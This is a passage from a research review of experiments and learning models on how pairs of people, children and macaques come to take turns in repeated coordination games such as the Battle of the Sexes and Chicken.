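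Experience also makes it harder again for identical players to get started. If both yield first to show they are willing to take turns, both end up at the bad spot. This happened in more than 16% of first rounds between two experienced players in Hong Kong, but in only about 1% of all rounds. Most of these pairs still went on to alternate.

### Teaching a partner to take turns

The students could not talk, so anyone who wanted to alternate had to show it through their moves. A player could switch between yielding and insisting each round until the partner joined in. Cason and colleagues call this teaching, because the player gives up income now to show the partner a pattern that would benefit both later.

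The payoffs determine how much a player loses by trying to teach a partner to take turns. Suppose the partner keeps insisting. With low conflict, a teacher who alternates earns 42 and 49 in successive rounds, an average of 45.5, while insisting every time would earn 49. The teacher therefore loses 3.5 a round, and a single round of successful turn-taking, which earns 21 more than mutual insisting, makes up for six rounds of teaching. With high conflict, the teacher averages 40 instead of 60. Each round of teaching then loses 20, which takes two rounds of turn-taking to recover, and the game may end after any round.

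Most pairs that took turns began doing so quickly. In 57 of the 145 games with turn-taking, the pair alternated from the first round. The median pair needed three rounds to reach the pattern, which is the minimum needed to detect it. In one of the slower low-conflict games, the teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner insisted every time, and the partner began to yield only after the teacher had apparently given up.

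Cason and colleagues define the teacher as the player who started alternating first or, if both started at once, the player who yielded in the first round. When only one member of a successful pair had taken turns before, that player was the teacher in 29 of 42 cases. In the high-conflict version, experienced players with an inexperienced partner yielded in the first round nearly 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for their partners.

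Teaching was worthwhile when conflict was low. Successful teachers earned 65.3 per round and unsuccessful ones 48.3, so teachers needed to succeed only about 4% of the time to beat the 49 available from mutual insisting, and they succeeded 48% of the time. When conflict was high, successful teachers earned 65.5 and unsuccessful ones 54.2. They needed to succeed 51% of the time to beat the corresponding 60, but succeeded only 32% of the time. High-conflict teachers therefore averaged about 58 per round, slightly less than they would have earned by never trying to teach.

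These success rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Cason and colleagues count a game as a failed lesson if one player yielded before the other and the pair never took turns, even if that player yielded only once. They found 201 such games. If failed lessons include only games in which the teacher yielded, insisted and then yielded again at least once, 74 remain, and the overall success rate rises from 41% to 66%.

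A partner also has a reason not to learn. With low conflict, a partner who keeps insisting while the teacher alternates earns 98 and 49 in successive rounds. The average of 73.5 is more than the 70 from taking turns. With high conflict, the average is 90. Refusing to learn earns more for as long as the teacher persists, so a player who understood the pattern might pretend not to. Few players seem to have done this. In 110 of the 120 longer games in which only one player was experienced and the pair never took turns, the experienced player yielded at least once. The tactic also didn't increase earnings over a whole game. With low conflict, players who had taken turns before but now never yielded earned 56.4 per round, compared with 62.6 for those who yielded at some point. With high conflict, the two groups earned the same.

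Teaching works slowly here partly because the players choose simultaneously, so a teacher learns only after the round whether the offer succeeded. Players who can watch each other move have other ways to make an offer. The amount of teaching also depends on who takes part, even within one university, since economics and finance students were less likely than other students to be the teacher in a successful pair.

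### Talk, and players who refuse to take turns

Sibly and colleagues added two variants to their Battle of the Sexes. In both variants, players get 11 each if they both insist, which is more than a player gets by yielding to someone who insists. Sixteen pairs played each game without communicating, and another sixteen could exchange messages that cost nothing and weren't binding, which economists call cheap talk.

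| Game | One insists, the other yields | Both insist | Took turns without messages | Took turns with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 20 and 10 | 0 each | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Low-conflict variant | 20 and 10 | 11 each | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| High-conflict variant | 29 and 1 | 11 each | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, messages can help players agree on who goes first. In the variants, messages should make no difference if everyone cares only about money. Insisting always pays more in the last round, and the players knew that round 30 was the last. Nobody could then be rewarded for yielding in round 29, so players should insist there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet most pairs without messages took turns, and so did every pair with them.

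Without messages, the degree of conflict made no statistically significant difference to turn-taking. This is only weak evidence that conflict doesn't matter, because 16 pairs per game are too few to detect anything but a large effect. More surprisingly, these rates are much higher than those in Hong Kong, where only 18% of low-conflict pairs and 4% of high-conflict pairs took turns in their first game. The ratio of the better to the worse payoff doesn't explain the difference, because it was 29 in Tasmania's high-conflict variant and only 6 in Hong Kong's. The loss from a failed offer, relative to the gain from alternating, may explain some of it. A player who yielded to one who insisted lost 10 in Tasmania, where alternating gained 4 a round, and 40 in Hong Kong, where it gained 10. The Tasmanian pairs also had a guaranteed 30 rounds. In Hong Kong, where chance determined the length of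 each game, longer games were significantly more likely to produce turn-taking, so rates in short experiments may be low partly because players ran out of time.

The known final round allowed Sibly and colleagues to look for different kinds of player. They distinguish three:

- A cooperative player values taking turns for its own sake, and will yield in the last round if it is their turn.
- A self-seeking player takes turns while this pays, then insists at the end.
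- A competitive player can't bear to earn less than the partner in any round, and so never agrees to yield.

In the two variants without messages, 9 of the 20 pairs who took turns continued through the last round. In the other 11, a player broke off in one of the last two rounds. With messages, 23 of the 32 pairs continued through the last round. In the experiment with five partners, Sibly and colleagues classified individual students. Without messages, 13 of 32 students behaved like cooperative players, 7 like self-seeking players and 6 like competitive players. With messages, 21 behaved like cooperative players, 5 like self-seeking players and none like competitive players. The remaining six students in each group fitted no single type.

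A competitive player leads to dominance in the Battle of the Sexes but to deadlock in the two variants. In the Battle of the Sexes, a partner who recognises that the other will never yield does best by giving way, while in the variants the same partner does best by insisting too. A self-seeking player in the Battle of the Sexes can also win permanent dominance by pretending to be competitive, but only if they have not yet yielded. One student in the Battle of the Sexes with messages told their partner that they would insist no matter what, and kept this up for some time before relenting.

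Sibly and colleagues conclude that talking makes competitive players cooperative. They reject the idea that the silent pairs failed to understand turn-taking, because in all but one of the silent pairs where both players ended up insisting on their own preferred outcome, one player had tried to start taking turns. But this shows only that one player in each of those pairs understood. The partner may have missed the point, as the slow learner in Hong Kong apparently did, and a message could then have helped by explaining the pattern. Pairs who could talk didn't play competitively, which fits both explanations.

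### When fairness and efficiency point to different outcomes

In the games so far, equal turns also meant equal payoffs. Romero and Zhang separated the two in an experiment with 144 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. The second player always got 10 from their favoured outcome, while the first player got between 10 and 50 from theirs, depending on the game. In both cases the other player got 0. Each student played five games of between 67 and 142 rounds, with a new partner for each game. Half started with the symmetric game and moved to increasingly unequal ones, and the other half played the games in reverse order.

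The table shows where pairs ended up in the unequal games.

| Final pattern | Began with the symmetric game | Began with the most unequal game | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 34% | 12% | 23% |
| Equal payoffs | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Always the first player's favourite | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Always the second player's favourite | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| None of these | 44% | 53% | 49% |

About half of the pairs never settled on a coordinated pattern, even though they had far more time than those in Hong Kong. Unequal payoffs were part of the reason. In the opening game, before anyone had experience, about six in ten pairs reached one of the fair or efficient patterns when the game was symmetric, but only about three in ten did when it was the most unequal. Pairs in the most unequal game coordinated in almost as many rounds (57%, compared with 64% in the symmetric game), but they had more trouble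 agreeing on a lasting arrangement.

Some of these disagreements were about fairness. In one game with payoffs of 20 and 10, the first player kept alternating while the second held out for equal payoffs, and both averaged 4.5, less than either plan would have given them. Another pair began alternating within three rounds, but the second player then broke the pattern. After both held out for several rounds, they settled on equal payoffs. Romero and Zhang see a self-serving bias in such cases, since first players tended to propose equal turns and second players equal payoffs.

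Very few pairs settled on the outcome with the largest total, and those who did were probably not trying to maximise it. Just as many pairs settled on the second player's favourite, which has the smallest total of any coordinated outcome. Every second player who ended up always yielding had also been the first player in another game, and in that game had either always yielded or been stuck in mutual insisting. A player who wanted the largest total would have insisted as the first player and tried to get the partner to yield. Dominance in this experiment seems to have depended on who gave way, and it was about equally likely to favour either side.

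The order of the games influenced whether pairs took equal turns or equalised their payoffs. Both orders had the same third game, with payoffs of 30 and 10. In that game, 33% of the pairs who had started with the symmetric game took equal turns and 14% equalised their payoffs. Among pairs who had started with the most unequal game, 19% took equal turns and 25% equalised their payoffs. These differences are large but only marginally significant, because the students played in groups of six and there were only 12 groups for each order. Romero and Zhang suggest that players who start with a symmetric game, where taking equal turns also equalises payoffs, continue this simpler pattern in games where it no longer does.

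Players carry over more than a sequence of moves. Equal payoffs require a different cycle in every game, yet pairs in which both players had already equalised payoffs with earlier partners were 86 percentage points more likely to do so than pairs in which neither had. The sorting problem from Hong Kong also applies here. Of the 288 unequal games, 52 ended in payoff-equalising cycles, and one pair settled on a cycle that repeated only every 17 rounds. The theoretical case for alternation rests partly on its simplicity, but these players were willing to learn something more complicated when they considered it fairer.

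### Repeated Chicken

There is less evidence about turn-taking in Chicken. Cason and colleagues list a 1997 experiment by Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir among those that recorded it. Other experimenters have used the repeated game to study different questions. *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Engle-Warnick, 2007) compares how the history of play affects decisions in Chicken, Hawk-Dove and three other games. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) studied which one-shot equilibria people approach, including correlated equilibria, and deliberately gave players little information.

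Results from the fishing game may not apply to Chicken, because an offer to take turns is harder to recognise there. In the fishing game, mutual yielding is the worst outcome for the pair, so a player who yields is unlikely to be proposing that both do so. In Chicken, mutual yielding is a decent result, so a player who yields in the first round might be offering to take turns or might hope that both will yield from then on. Either plan fails if the partner guesses wrong. Cason and colleagues suggest studying teaching in Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes next.

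### Players who know less about each other

Alternation is less attractive when the value of a turn varies than when it is fixed. In *Which way to cooperate*, Kaplan and Ruffle had pairs repeatedly decide whether to enter a market that was worth much less to each player if both entered. The value of entering changed from round to round, and each player knew only their own. Players could cooperate by alternating or by entering only when their own value was above a cutoff. Alternating prevents both players from entering at once, but it sometimes gives the turn to the player who values it less. Pairs tended to alternate when the possible values were similar and to use cutoffs when the values were widely spread.

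Players may also not know each other's payoffs at all. Mitropoulos (2001) reports that in earlier experiments with very little information, fixed pairs could hardly coordinate even when their interests didn't conflict. Arifovic and Ledyard repeated their own experiment with players who saw only their own payoffs. In both a symmetric and a mildly unequal game, hiding the other player's payoffs made alternation rarer and a fixed outcome more common. In the symmetric game, the share of pairs who alternated fell from 40% to 29%, while the share who settled on one outcome rose from 30% to 52%. In the unequal game, alternation fell from 40% to 5%, which was a single pair. Each condition had only about 20 pairs. The gap between 29% and 5% surprised Arifovic and Ledyard, since these players couldn't know whether their payoffs were equal.

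## Experiments in which the players can see each other move

When two players choose at the same moment, each has to guess whether the other will insist on the better outcome. If they can see each other move, one of them can still yield in time to avoid miscoordination. But a player can also use visible moves as a threat, by continuing towards the better outcome to show that they don't intend to yield. Whoever turns away first gets the worse payoff. Visibility should therefore reduce miscoordination, but it is less clear whether it favours turn-taking or dominance, or whether players who can see each other need a convention at all.

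### The Battle of the Exes in real time

Hawkins and Goldstone compared simultaneous and real-time play in the Battle of the Exes. They recruited 284 pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each player moved a triangle on a shared screen to one of two targets, one at the top and one at the bottom. One target always paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents for some pairs and 4 cents for the rest. The computer randomly chose which target was at the top in each round. Pairs with the smaller payoff gap played 60 rounds and pairs with the larger gap played 50, to bring the two groups' total earnings closer together.

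In the simultaneous version, both players secretly picked a target and then had no control while their triangles travelled there. In the real-time version, they could change direction at any point on the way, which took about eight seconds. A round ended when one player reached a target. If the other player was inside a ring around the same target at that moment, both got nothing. Otherwise, the player who arrived got that target's value and the other player got the value of the remaining target. Both triangles moved at the same speed, so neither player could win by being faster.

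The results below cover 223 pairs, because Hawkins and Goldstone excluded pairs in which a player dropped out or stopped paying attention.

| | Simultaneous, 2 and 1 cents | Simultaneous, 4 and 1 cents | Real time, 2 and 1 cents | Real time, 4 and 1 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs analysed | 52 | 56 | 46 | 69 |
| Efficiency | about 0.70 | about 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fairness ratio | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
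| Surprisal | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Every round without a collision pays the pair the same total, so efficiency is the share of rounds without a collision. Players who chose simultaneously collided in about 30% of rounds, and players who could react to each other collided in 16%. Both rates are well below those in the one-shot randomising equilibrium, where players would collide in 56% of rounds with payoffs of 2 and 1, and in 68% with payoffs of 4 and 1. The size of the larger payoff made no significant difference to efficiency in either version, though it would in that equilibrium.

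Real-time pairs also divided the better payoff more equally, but the evidence is firm only when the prize was 4 cents. With a prize of 2 cents, the difference between 0.62 and 0.69 was not statistically significant.

An average fairness ratio of 0.69 doesn't show how many pairs took turns. Every pair might have had a moderately unequal split, such as 25 wins to 17, or 69% of the pairs might have split the wins exactly while one player won every time in the rest. If a coin toss had decided who won each coordinated round, the average ratio would have been about 0.8, so in at least some of the real-time pairs, one player must have won more often than chance would explain. Hawkins and Goldstone also note that the fairness scores were bimodal to varying degrees, meaning they clustered around two values. This would fit a mixture in which some pairs shared the better payoff and others had one dominant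 player.

Hawkins and Goldstone compared the pairs' conventions in a supplement and give one result in the article. Pairs who chose simultaneously adopted the signal-based convention, in which one player always goes to the top target and the other to the bottom, more often than real-time pairs did. Players can follow this rule without seeing each other's current move, which may be why it was more common among the simultaneous pairs.

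### Why a bigger prize made behaviour more regular

Hawkins and Goldstone used surprisal to measure how regular each pair's behaviour was. The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, an event that is certain has a surprisal of 0, the result of a coin toss has a surprisal of 1, and an event with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2. For each pair, they estimated how likely each outcome was given the previous one, then averaged the surprisal over all rounds.

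If two players alternate strictly, a win for A always follows a win for B, so their average surprisal is 0. If they alternate except in about one round in ten, when the previous winner wins again, the average rises to 0.47. A pair in which one player always wins also scores 0, so low surprisal indicates a stable pattern but doesn't distinguish turn-taking from dominance.

When a pair uses the signal-based convention, the computer's random placement decides who wins, so the pair would look random in a record of winners. Hawkins and Goldstone therefore also calculated surprisal from a record of which position a player went to, and used the lower of the two values.

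In the simultaneous version, surprisal was about the same for both prizes. In the real-time version, pairs playing for 4 cents had the most stable behaviour of all four groups (surprisal of 0.56) and pairs playing for 2 cents had the least stable (0.71). These two groups were equally efficient and fair, so the 2-cent pairs avoided collisions and shared the prize about as well as the 4-cent pairs, but in a less regular pattern.

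Hawkins and Goldstone measured when players gave way within a round. If both players headed for the better target, the measure is the fraction of the round that had passed before one of them turned away. It is 0 if the players set off for different targets and 1 if neither gave way.

In the early rounds, players competing for 4 cents held out longer than players competing for 2 cents. About a fifth of the way through the experiment this reversed, and from then on the 4-cent pairs settled their disputes earlier in the round. Towards the end, the 2-cent pairs began to hold out longer again, while the 4-cent pairs did not.

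Disputes at the start are longer with the larger prize, as one would expect from Lau and Mui's degree of conflict, which is 4 with that prize and 2 with the smaller one.

Hawkins and Goldstone explain the later stability by comparing pedestrians with drivers. People walking through a crowded market avoid each other without any rule about who passes on which side. Drivers need a rule because a mistake could kill them. Players with little at stake can likewise settle each round as it unfolds, but a bigger prize gives them a reason to agree on a pattern that settles future rounds in advance. Hawkins and Goldstone call this social canalization, after an idea in biology. If animals can reliably develop a trait during their own lifetimes, there is less evolutionary pressure for it to become innate. Similarly, players who can reliably avoid a collision within a round have less need for a convention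 that lasts across rounds.

If this account is right, conventions should have spared the 4-cent pairs some collisions, yet they were no more efficient than the 2-cent pairs. Fewer collisions late in the game may have made up for more collisions early on. The timing of the disputes is consistent with this, but an average over the whole game can't confirm it. Hawkins and Goldstone also tested only two prize sizes, and they recruited each group in a separate batch, so differences between the batches could have contributed. The number of rounds is an unlikely explanation, since the less stable pairs had ten more rounds to establish a pattern. Freire and colleagues later built learning agents to reproduce these human results.

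### Taking turns without rounds

The players in this experiment could watch each other, but the game still came in rounds, so both always knew when one turn had ended and the next had begun. *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory* (Zhao, 2021) compared play with and without rounds. Its 84 participants played twelve two-minute games of the Battle of the Sexes online, each with a randomly drawn partner. Some played in continuous time. They could switch between their two options whenever they liked, saw their partner's choice almost immediately, and earned points for as long as the two of them were coordinated. The others played each game in 20 periods of six seconds and could not see their partner's choice until the period ended.

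There were good reasons to expect continuous time to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting. Hawkins and Goldstone cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which the median rate of cooperation in this game was 90% in continuous time and 50% when players had eight short rounds instead. A player who defects in continuous time can expect a response almost at once. But players who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only have to keep doing the same thing, whereas players who want to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes have to leave a coordinated outcome that is paying both of them. Without periods, they also have to agree on how long each turn should last.

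Zhao found that pairs were coordinated 63% to 68% of the time in continuous time, depending on the payoffs, and 69% to 71% of the time with periods. The difference was not significant. But pairs behaved very differently in the two conditions, as the table shows for the second half of each game.

| | Continuous time | Six-second periods |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated, with time divided about equally | 24% | 53% |
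| Coordinated, but mostly on one player's favourite | 23% | 6% |
| Coordinated less than 80% of the time | 53% | 41% |

Zhao counts the pairs in the first row as alternating. The time they spent at the two outcomes could differ by at most 20% of the total, so a pair who spent five periods at one player's favourite and three at the other's would qualify, but a pair who split them six and two would fall into the second row. The 23% therefore overstates how often one player dominated completely, though pairs in continuous time still clearly shared the favoured outcome less equally.

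Players in continuous time did use their ability to react. Compared with players whose games were divided into periods, they coordinated sooner at the start of a game and got out of each miscoordination faster. But they didn't improve with practice. They were coordinated 67% of the time in their first six games and 64% in their last six, whereas the players with periods improved from 66% to 73%.

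The difference lies in how pairs moved from one player's favourite outcome to the other's. With periods, both players usually switched at the same moment, and 82% of departures from a coordinated outcome led directly to the other one. In continuous time, almost no departures did. In 61% of cases, the player who was earning less switched first, and both players then earned nothing until the favoured player gave way. The favoured player switched first and the partner followed in only 14% of cases. The remaining 25% of departures failed to reach the other outcome.

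These figures also suggest that few players in continuous time were teaching their partners to take turns, as some students in Hong Kong did. A teacher would yield first to give the partner a turn and insist first to take the next one, so the two routes would be about equally common. In Zhao's experiment, the player doing worse usually claimed a turn, and the player doing better seldom offered one. In the last 30 seconds of a game, players in continuous time also became less willing to stay at their partner's favourite.

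The evidence against continuous time isn't conclusive. In an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, Zhao found that pairs were coordinated more often in continuous time than when play was divided into periods. They also seemed to alternate more, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

*Taking turns in continuous time* (Zhao, 2021), the published version of the later experiment, added a third environment that ran in continuous time but gave players a discrete signal with no effect on their payoffs. Players were much better at coordinating and alternating with the signal. They could already see each other's choices without it, so their main difficulty in continuous time was probably the lack of a shared cue for when to swap. A signal can help players alternate just by giving them that cue, whereas the random event in a signal-based convention decides who is favoured.

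Players may also carry over a pattern of turn-taking from an earlier game. In *Gradualism and Spillover Across Time Environments*, Zhao (2023) had participants switch from a fast pace of interaction to a slow one, or the reverse. In the Battle of the Sexes, how they had alternated at the first pace significantly influenced how they played at the second.

### Children with toy trains

In *Children Coordinate in a Recurrent Social Dilemma by Taking Turns*, Grueneisen and Tomasello studied 20 pairs of five-year-olds. The children in each pair went to the same daycare centre, so unlike strangers at separate computers, they already knew each other. Each child had a toy train carrying three marbles, which they could exchange for stickers. The trains started at opposite ends of a track and moved towards each other, and each child could set a switch to send their own train straight ahead or onto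 a side track. If both trains went straight, they crashed and the children got nothing. Otherwise, a train that went straight kept all three marbles and a train that took the side track kept one.

Grueneisen and Tomasello describe this as a game of Chicken. If both trains swerved, each child kept one marble, no more than a child got by swerving alone. Swerving together was therefore a worse compromise than taking turns, which gave each child an average of two marbles a round.

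From their starting positions, the children could not see each other's switches, and a barrier kept them from interfering with each other's choices. But they could talk freely, and they had about 30 seconds in each round to negotiate before the trains reached the switches. The experiment therefore mainly tests what children do when they can argue face to face.

Over 12 rounds, the pairs won an average of 41.3 marbles out of a possible 48. They would have won 30 by choosing at random. Twelve of the 20 pairs took turns significantly more often than chance, and eight of those twelve had explicitly agreed to do so. Pairs who took more turns divided the marbles more equally but won only slightly more in total, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is expected because a pair can win just as many marbles when one player dominates.

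Pairs who took turns had fewer conflicts, protested less and reached more agreements. In a conflict, both children kept insisting that their own train should go straight, or fell silent after each had said so. Grueneisen and Tomasello conclude that taking turns made the interaction less antagonistic, but children who rarely argued may also have found it easier to agree on taking turns. Friendship made no difference to how equally the children divided the marbles.

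To find out which child was dominant, Grueneisen and Tomasello left each pair alone with a toy for a minute and timed how long each child handled it. They also asked the teachers which child was more dominant in everyday play. Using both measures, they identified a dominant child in 15 of the 20 pairs. Dominant children won more marbles than their partners, but only in pairs that rarely took turns. In one pair, the dominant child went straight and the other child swerved in all 12 rounds.

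Neither child could touch the other's switch, so physical force can't explain this. The dominant child may have convinced the partner that they would go straight whatever happened, which would leave swerving as the partner's best choice. The less dominant children could have let the trains crash a few times to make their partners reconsider, but Grueneisen and Tomasello suggest that they may have preferred one certain marble to a gamble on three.

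A known difference in dominance can help a pair start in different roles, as ownership does in Maynard Smith's example. But it doesn't force them to keep those roles, and most of these children took turns. Pairs with a larger difference in dominance, judged by how long each child had held the toy, didn't take turns less, but with so few pairs the experiment could have detected only a strong relationship.

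Many of the children who agreed to take turns said it was fair. Yet pairs who took turns more often didn't use words like "must" or appeal to rules any more than other pairs did. Grueneisen and Tomasello therefore think the children treated taking turns as a useful compromise rather than an obligation.

### People and macaques at a transparent screen

Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, made the players' movements fully visible. They seated two players face to face on either side of a transparent touchscreen, which showed both players the same red target and blue target. Each player had learned in solo trials that one colour paid more, and the two players in a pair had learned to prefer different colours. If they touched the same target, both received a bonus of 2 units. The payoffs, written in terms of insisting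 on one's own colour and yielding to the other's, were as follows:

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| **A yields** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

A unit was worth 1.5 cents to the human players and about 0.14 ml of liquid to the macaques. The conflict is mild, because the player who yields still gets three quarters of what the other gets, and players still get something when they fail to coordinate. The experimenters did not explain the payoffs to either species. The human players knew only that their reward would depend on both players' choices, and had to work out the rest during a single session of 300 or 400 rounds. The macaques had 4 to 25 sessions.

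Either player could move first, so a slower player had the chance to see which target the faster one was reaching for. The computer varied at random which colour appeared on the left. This made a signal-based convention possible, since two players who always touched the target on the same side would leave it to chance whose colour they got. By the end, the pairs had settled into these patterns:

| Pattern | Human pairs | Macaque pairs |
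|---|---|---|
| Taking turns between the two colours | 10 | 0 |
| Always the same colour (dominance) | 5 | 5 |
| Always the same side (signal-based) | 0 | 4 |
| No successful coordination | 4 | 0 |

Human pairs who took turns did so either every round or in longer blocks. When Moeller and colleagues questioned the players afterwards, 14 of the 20 in turn-taking pairs could describe the payoffs, compared with 1 of the 18 others. Some pairs may therefore have ended up with dominance or no coordination because they hadn't worked out the payoffs. Taking turns may also have helped players discover them.

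The four macaque pairs that always chose the same side divided the better payoff about equally. Moeller and colleagues think it very unlikely that the animals did so to be fair. Choosing a fixed side takes little effort, and a monkey can do it without paying attention to colour or to its partner's actions. In three of these pairs, one animal was clearly faster, and both animals settled on the side that was easier for the faster one to reach.

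Speed also predicted which monkey was favoured in the five pairs that always chose the same colour, as all five chose the faster monkey's colour. Social rank seems to have mattered less, although there were too few animals to test this properly. The smallest of the six monkeys, who was probably subordinate to all his partners, got his own colour in two of his three pairs. Human pairs that settled on one colour sometimes chose the faster player's too, but in at least one pair the faster player led the pair to the partner's colour.

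### Competitive turn-taking

None of the macaque pairs took turns on their own. To test whether macaques could follow a partner who changed colours, Moeller and colleagues trained two monkeys with a human partner who switched between red and blue about every 20 rounds. The monkeys mostly chose their own colour at first, but after several sessions they chose whichever colour the human chose.

In a late session, one of the monkeys moved at almost the same moment as the human when they coordinated on the monkey's own colour, but about a quarter of a second later when they coordinated on the human's colour, apparently waiting to see where the human was reaching. Moeller and colleagues then hid the human's hand behind a barrier for about a third of a session, leaving the face visible. Both monkeys went back to choosing their own colour, although the human continued to switch as before. The monkeys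 had been relying on what they could see in each round and had not learned the human's schedule.

The researchers then paired these two monkeys with each other. In one session, the pair alternated between the two colours in long blocks. On average, monkey A moved 117 milliseconds before monkey B when they coordinated on A's colour, and 90 milliseconds after B when they coordinated on B's. Moeller and colleagues used the difference in timing to estimate how likely each monkey was to have seen the other's choice before making its own. Each monkey yielded more often when it was more likely to have seen the other's choice, with a correlation of about 0.65 from round to round and above 0.9 after averaging over eight rounds.

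The researchers call this behaviour competitive turn-taking. The faster monkey insists on its own colour and the slower one follows, so the favoured role changes hands only when the other monkey becomes faster. At the end of a block, the leading monkey slowed down, while the follower sped up and chose its own colour. Both then insisted until one gave way.

In an agreed rotation, whose turn it is depends on the players' history. A player who went first last time yields this time, even if they could easily have moved sooner. In competitive turn-taking, it depends on who wins the current race, and no player gives up a turn they could have won. Both can produce the same sequence of winners, efficiency and fairness ratio. But competitive turn-taking produces equal shares only while the two players are about equally quick. When one is consistently faster, the same behaviour produces dominance.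 The trained monkeys showed this too. They mostly chose B's colour in the session before the one with long blocks, when B was faster, and A's colour in the session after it, when A was faster.

Most human pairs who took turns behaved differently from the monkeys. They usually switched colours without a round of miscoordination in between, and the faster player was about as likely to switch to the partner's colour as to their own. When they did miscoordinate, both players yielded about as often as both insisted. Only one of the ten pairs showed timing like the monkeys', and in that pair the lead shifted gradually over the session. Seeing each other move still seems to have helped the human players. The gap between the two players' movements was longer in pairs who took turns (103 milliseconds) than in other pairs (61 milliseconds), which suggests that one player often waited to see what the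 other would do.

The evidence for competitive turn-taking in macaques comes from a single pair of males, whose colour switching was statistically significant in only two of their six sessions together. Both had also spent many sessions with a human who changed colours in blocks, which may have taught them to switch as well as to watch their partner. When either of them played with an untrained partner, the pair settled on a fixed pattern again. In three of these four pairs the pattern was a single colour, always the untrained monkey's, so the trained monkeys did worse because they had learned to follow and their partners had not.

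People can also take turns in a partly competitive way. In Zhao's continuous-time games, the player who was earning less usually claimed the next turn by insisting on it. This resembles the two monkeys' contests more than the human pairs' smooth switches at the transparent screen. However, speed gave Zhao's players no direct advantage, since either could hold out for as long as they liked. The favoured player may have given way because they accepted their turn was over, or only because they saw their partner wouldn't back down.

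## Learning models built to reproduce human turn-taking

Many pairs of people learn to take turns. According to Arifovic and Ledyard, the learning models that economists most often use for repeated play instead all settle on one of the two fixed outcomes in the Battle of the Sexes, so one player dominates.

The oldest of these learning models, fictitious play, dates from 1951. A fictitious player counts how often the partner has made each move, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and makes the move with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a player gets 4 for insisting when the partner yields, 1 for yielding when the partner insists, and nothing otherwise. A fictitious player will then insist unless the partner has insisted in more than 80% of past rounds. If the partner alternates, it has insisted about half the time, so the player expects 2 from insisting and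 0.5 from yielding, and insists in every round. It earns 4 every second round and nothing in the others, an average of 2, whereas taking turns would earn 2.5. The player can't detect the alternation because it doesn't record the order of the partner's moves. Two fictitious players couldn't continue an alternation that someone else had started, because each would come to estimate the other's chance of insisting at 50%, and both would insist.

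Simple reinforcement models have a similar problem because they make a player repeat whichever move has earned more. When players alternate, insisting always earns 4 and yielding always earns 1, so they insist more often and the alternation breaks down.

### Predicting from the previous round

Vanderschraaf and Skyrms (2003), in *Learning to Take Turns*, extend fictitious play so that players can recognise patterns, and show that such players can learn to take turns spontaneously. Each player predicts the partner's next move from what happened in the previous round, rather than from one overall count. A player whose partner alternates learns that the partner yields after insisting and insists after yielding, so the best reply is to take turns. If both players learn this way, every round of alternation gives them more reason to expect the next one.

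They need not alternate, however, because a player who wants only the best payoff in the next round has no reason to prefer alternation to dominance. Suppose that after A wins a round, the pair are equally likely to form a habit of A winning again or of B winning next, and likewise after B wins. Half of the pairs that start with a win for A will then keep repeating it. In the other half, B wins next, and in half of those B keeps winning. Only one pair in four ends up alternating. Players who begin with different expectations would produce different proportions.

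Two identical players also have to break the symmetry between them. *Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes* (Andalman and Kemp, 2004), an MIT course project, tested this with players who assumed that their partner switches between two hidden states, each with its own probability of insisting. (Fictitious play amounts to assuming one state.) The players remembered their partner's last seven moves. Some averaged their prediction over every possible two-state partner, while others picked a single description of the partner that fitted those moves well and acted on it. Each kind of player played 100 games against a copy of itself, and only the players who picked a single description ever alternated.

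They succeeded because their method of finding a description of the partner's behaviour started from random guesses. After one typical sequence of four moves, two descriptions fitted that behaviour almost equally well, but one implied that the player should insist and the other that they should yield. Two copies of the player could therefore reach different conclusions by chance. When the player instead averaged over all descriptions and always made the best move, there was no randomness to separate the copies, so both made the same move in every round and earned nothing.

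Andalman and Kemp doubt that their successful player alternates for the same reason people do. It plans only one round ahead, and it lets a partner dominate more readily than people do. People may take turns because they expect a partner to rebel against anything less equal. Three people played against the program, and one settled into alternation with it.

### Finding turns by trial and error

Helbing and colleagues developed a learning model alongside an experiment of their own. In it, two drivers repeatedly choose between a freeway, which is fast when only one of them uses it, and a slower side road:

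| | B: freeway | B: side road |
|---|---|---|
| **A: freeway** | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| **A: side road** | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

Insisting in this game means taking the freeway. As in the fishing game, the main alternative to taking turns is for both players to insist in every round. Here that earns them 0, while taking turns earns each an average of 100.

The 24 pairs played for at least 300 rounds. The experimenters gave them a strong hint by telling them that everyone could average 100 points a round with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". Even so, most players discovered turn-taking only by chance. Seventeen pairs eventually alternated for good, and a pair that Helbing and colleagues present as typical took about 220 rounds to do so.

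Their explanation for the delay is simple arithmetic. Before a pair can notice that exchanging roles pays, both players have to change routes in the same round, in opposite directions. If the players change routes in a fraction r₁ and r₂ of rounds, the expected wait for this to happen by accident is

T = 2 / (r₁ × r₂).

Two players who each change routes in one round out of five will wait about 50 rounds before they start taking turns. If they change in only one round out of twenty, they will wait about 800 rounds, far longer than the experiment. Some pairs failed because one player hardly ever changed routes. The hint helped by making players change routes 75% more often than in control experiments. Pairs were also more likely to succeed if their members tended to change routes after both had taken the freeway. How players reacted to gains and losses in general made little difference.

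Helbing and colleagues first tried to model this turn-taking with equations from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. The equations predicted that both players would stay on the freeway, even when the strategies were sequences of up to four moves. A player who always takes the freeway earns 300 over two rounds against a partner who alternates, while one who takes turns with that partner earns 200.

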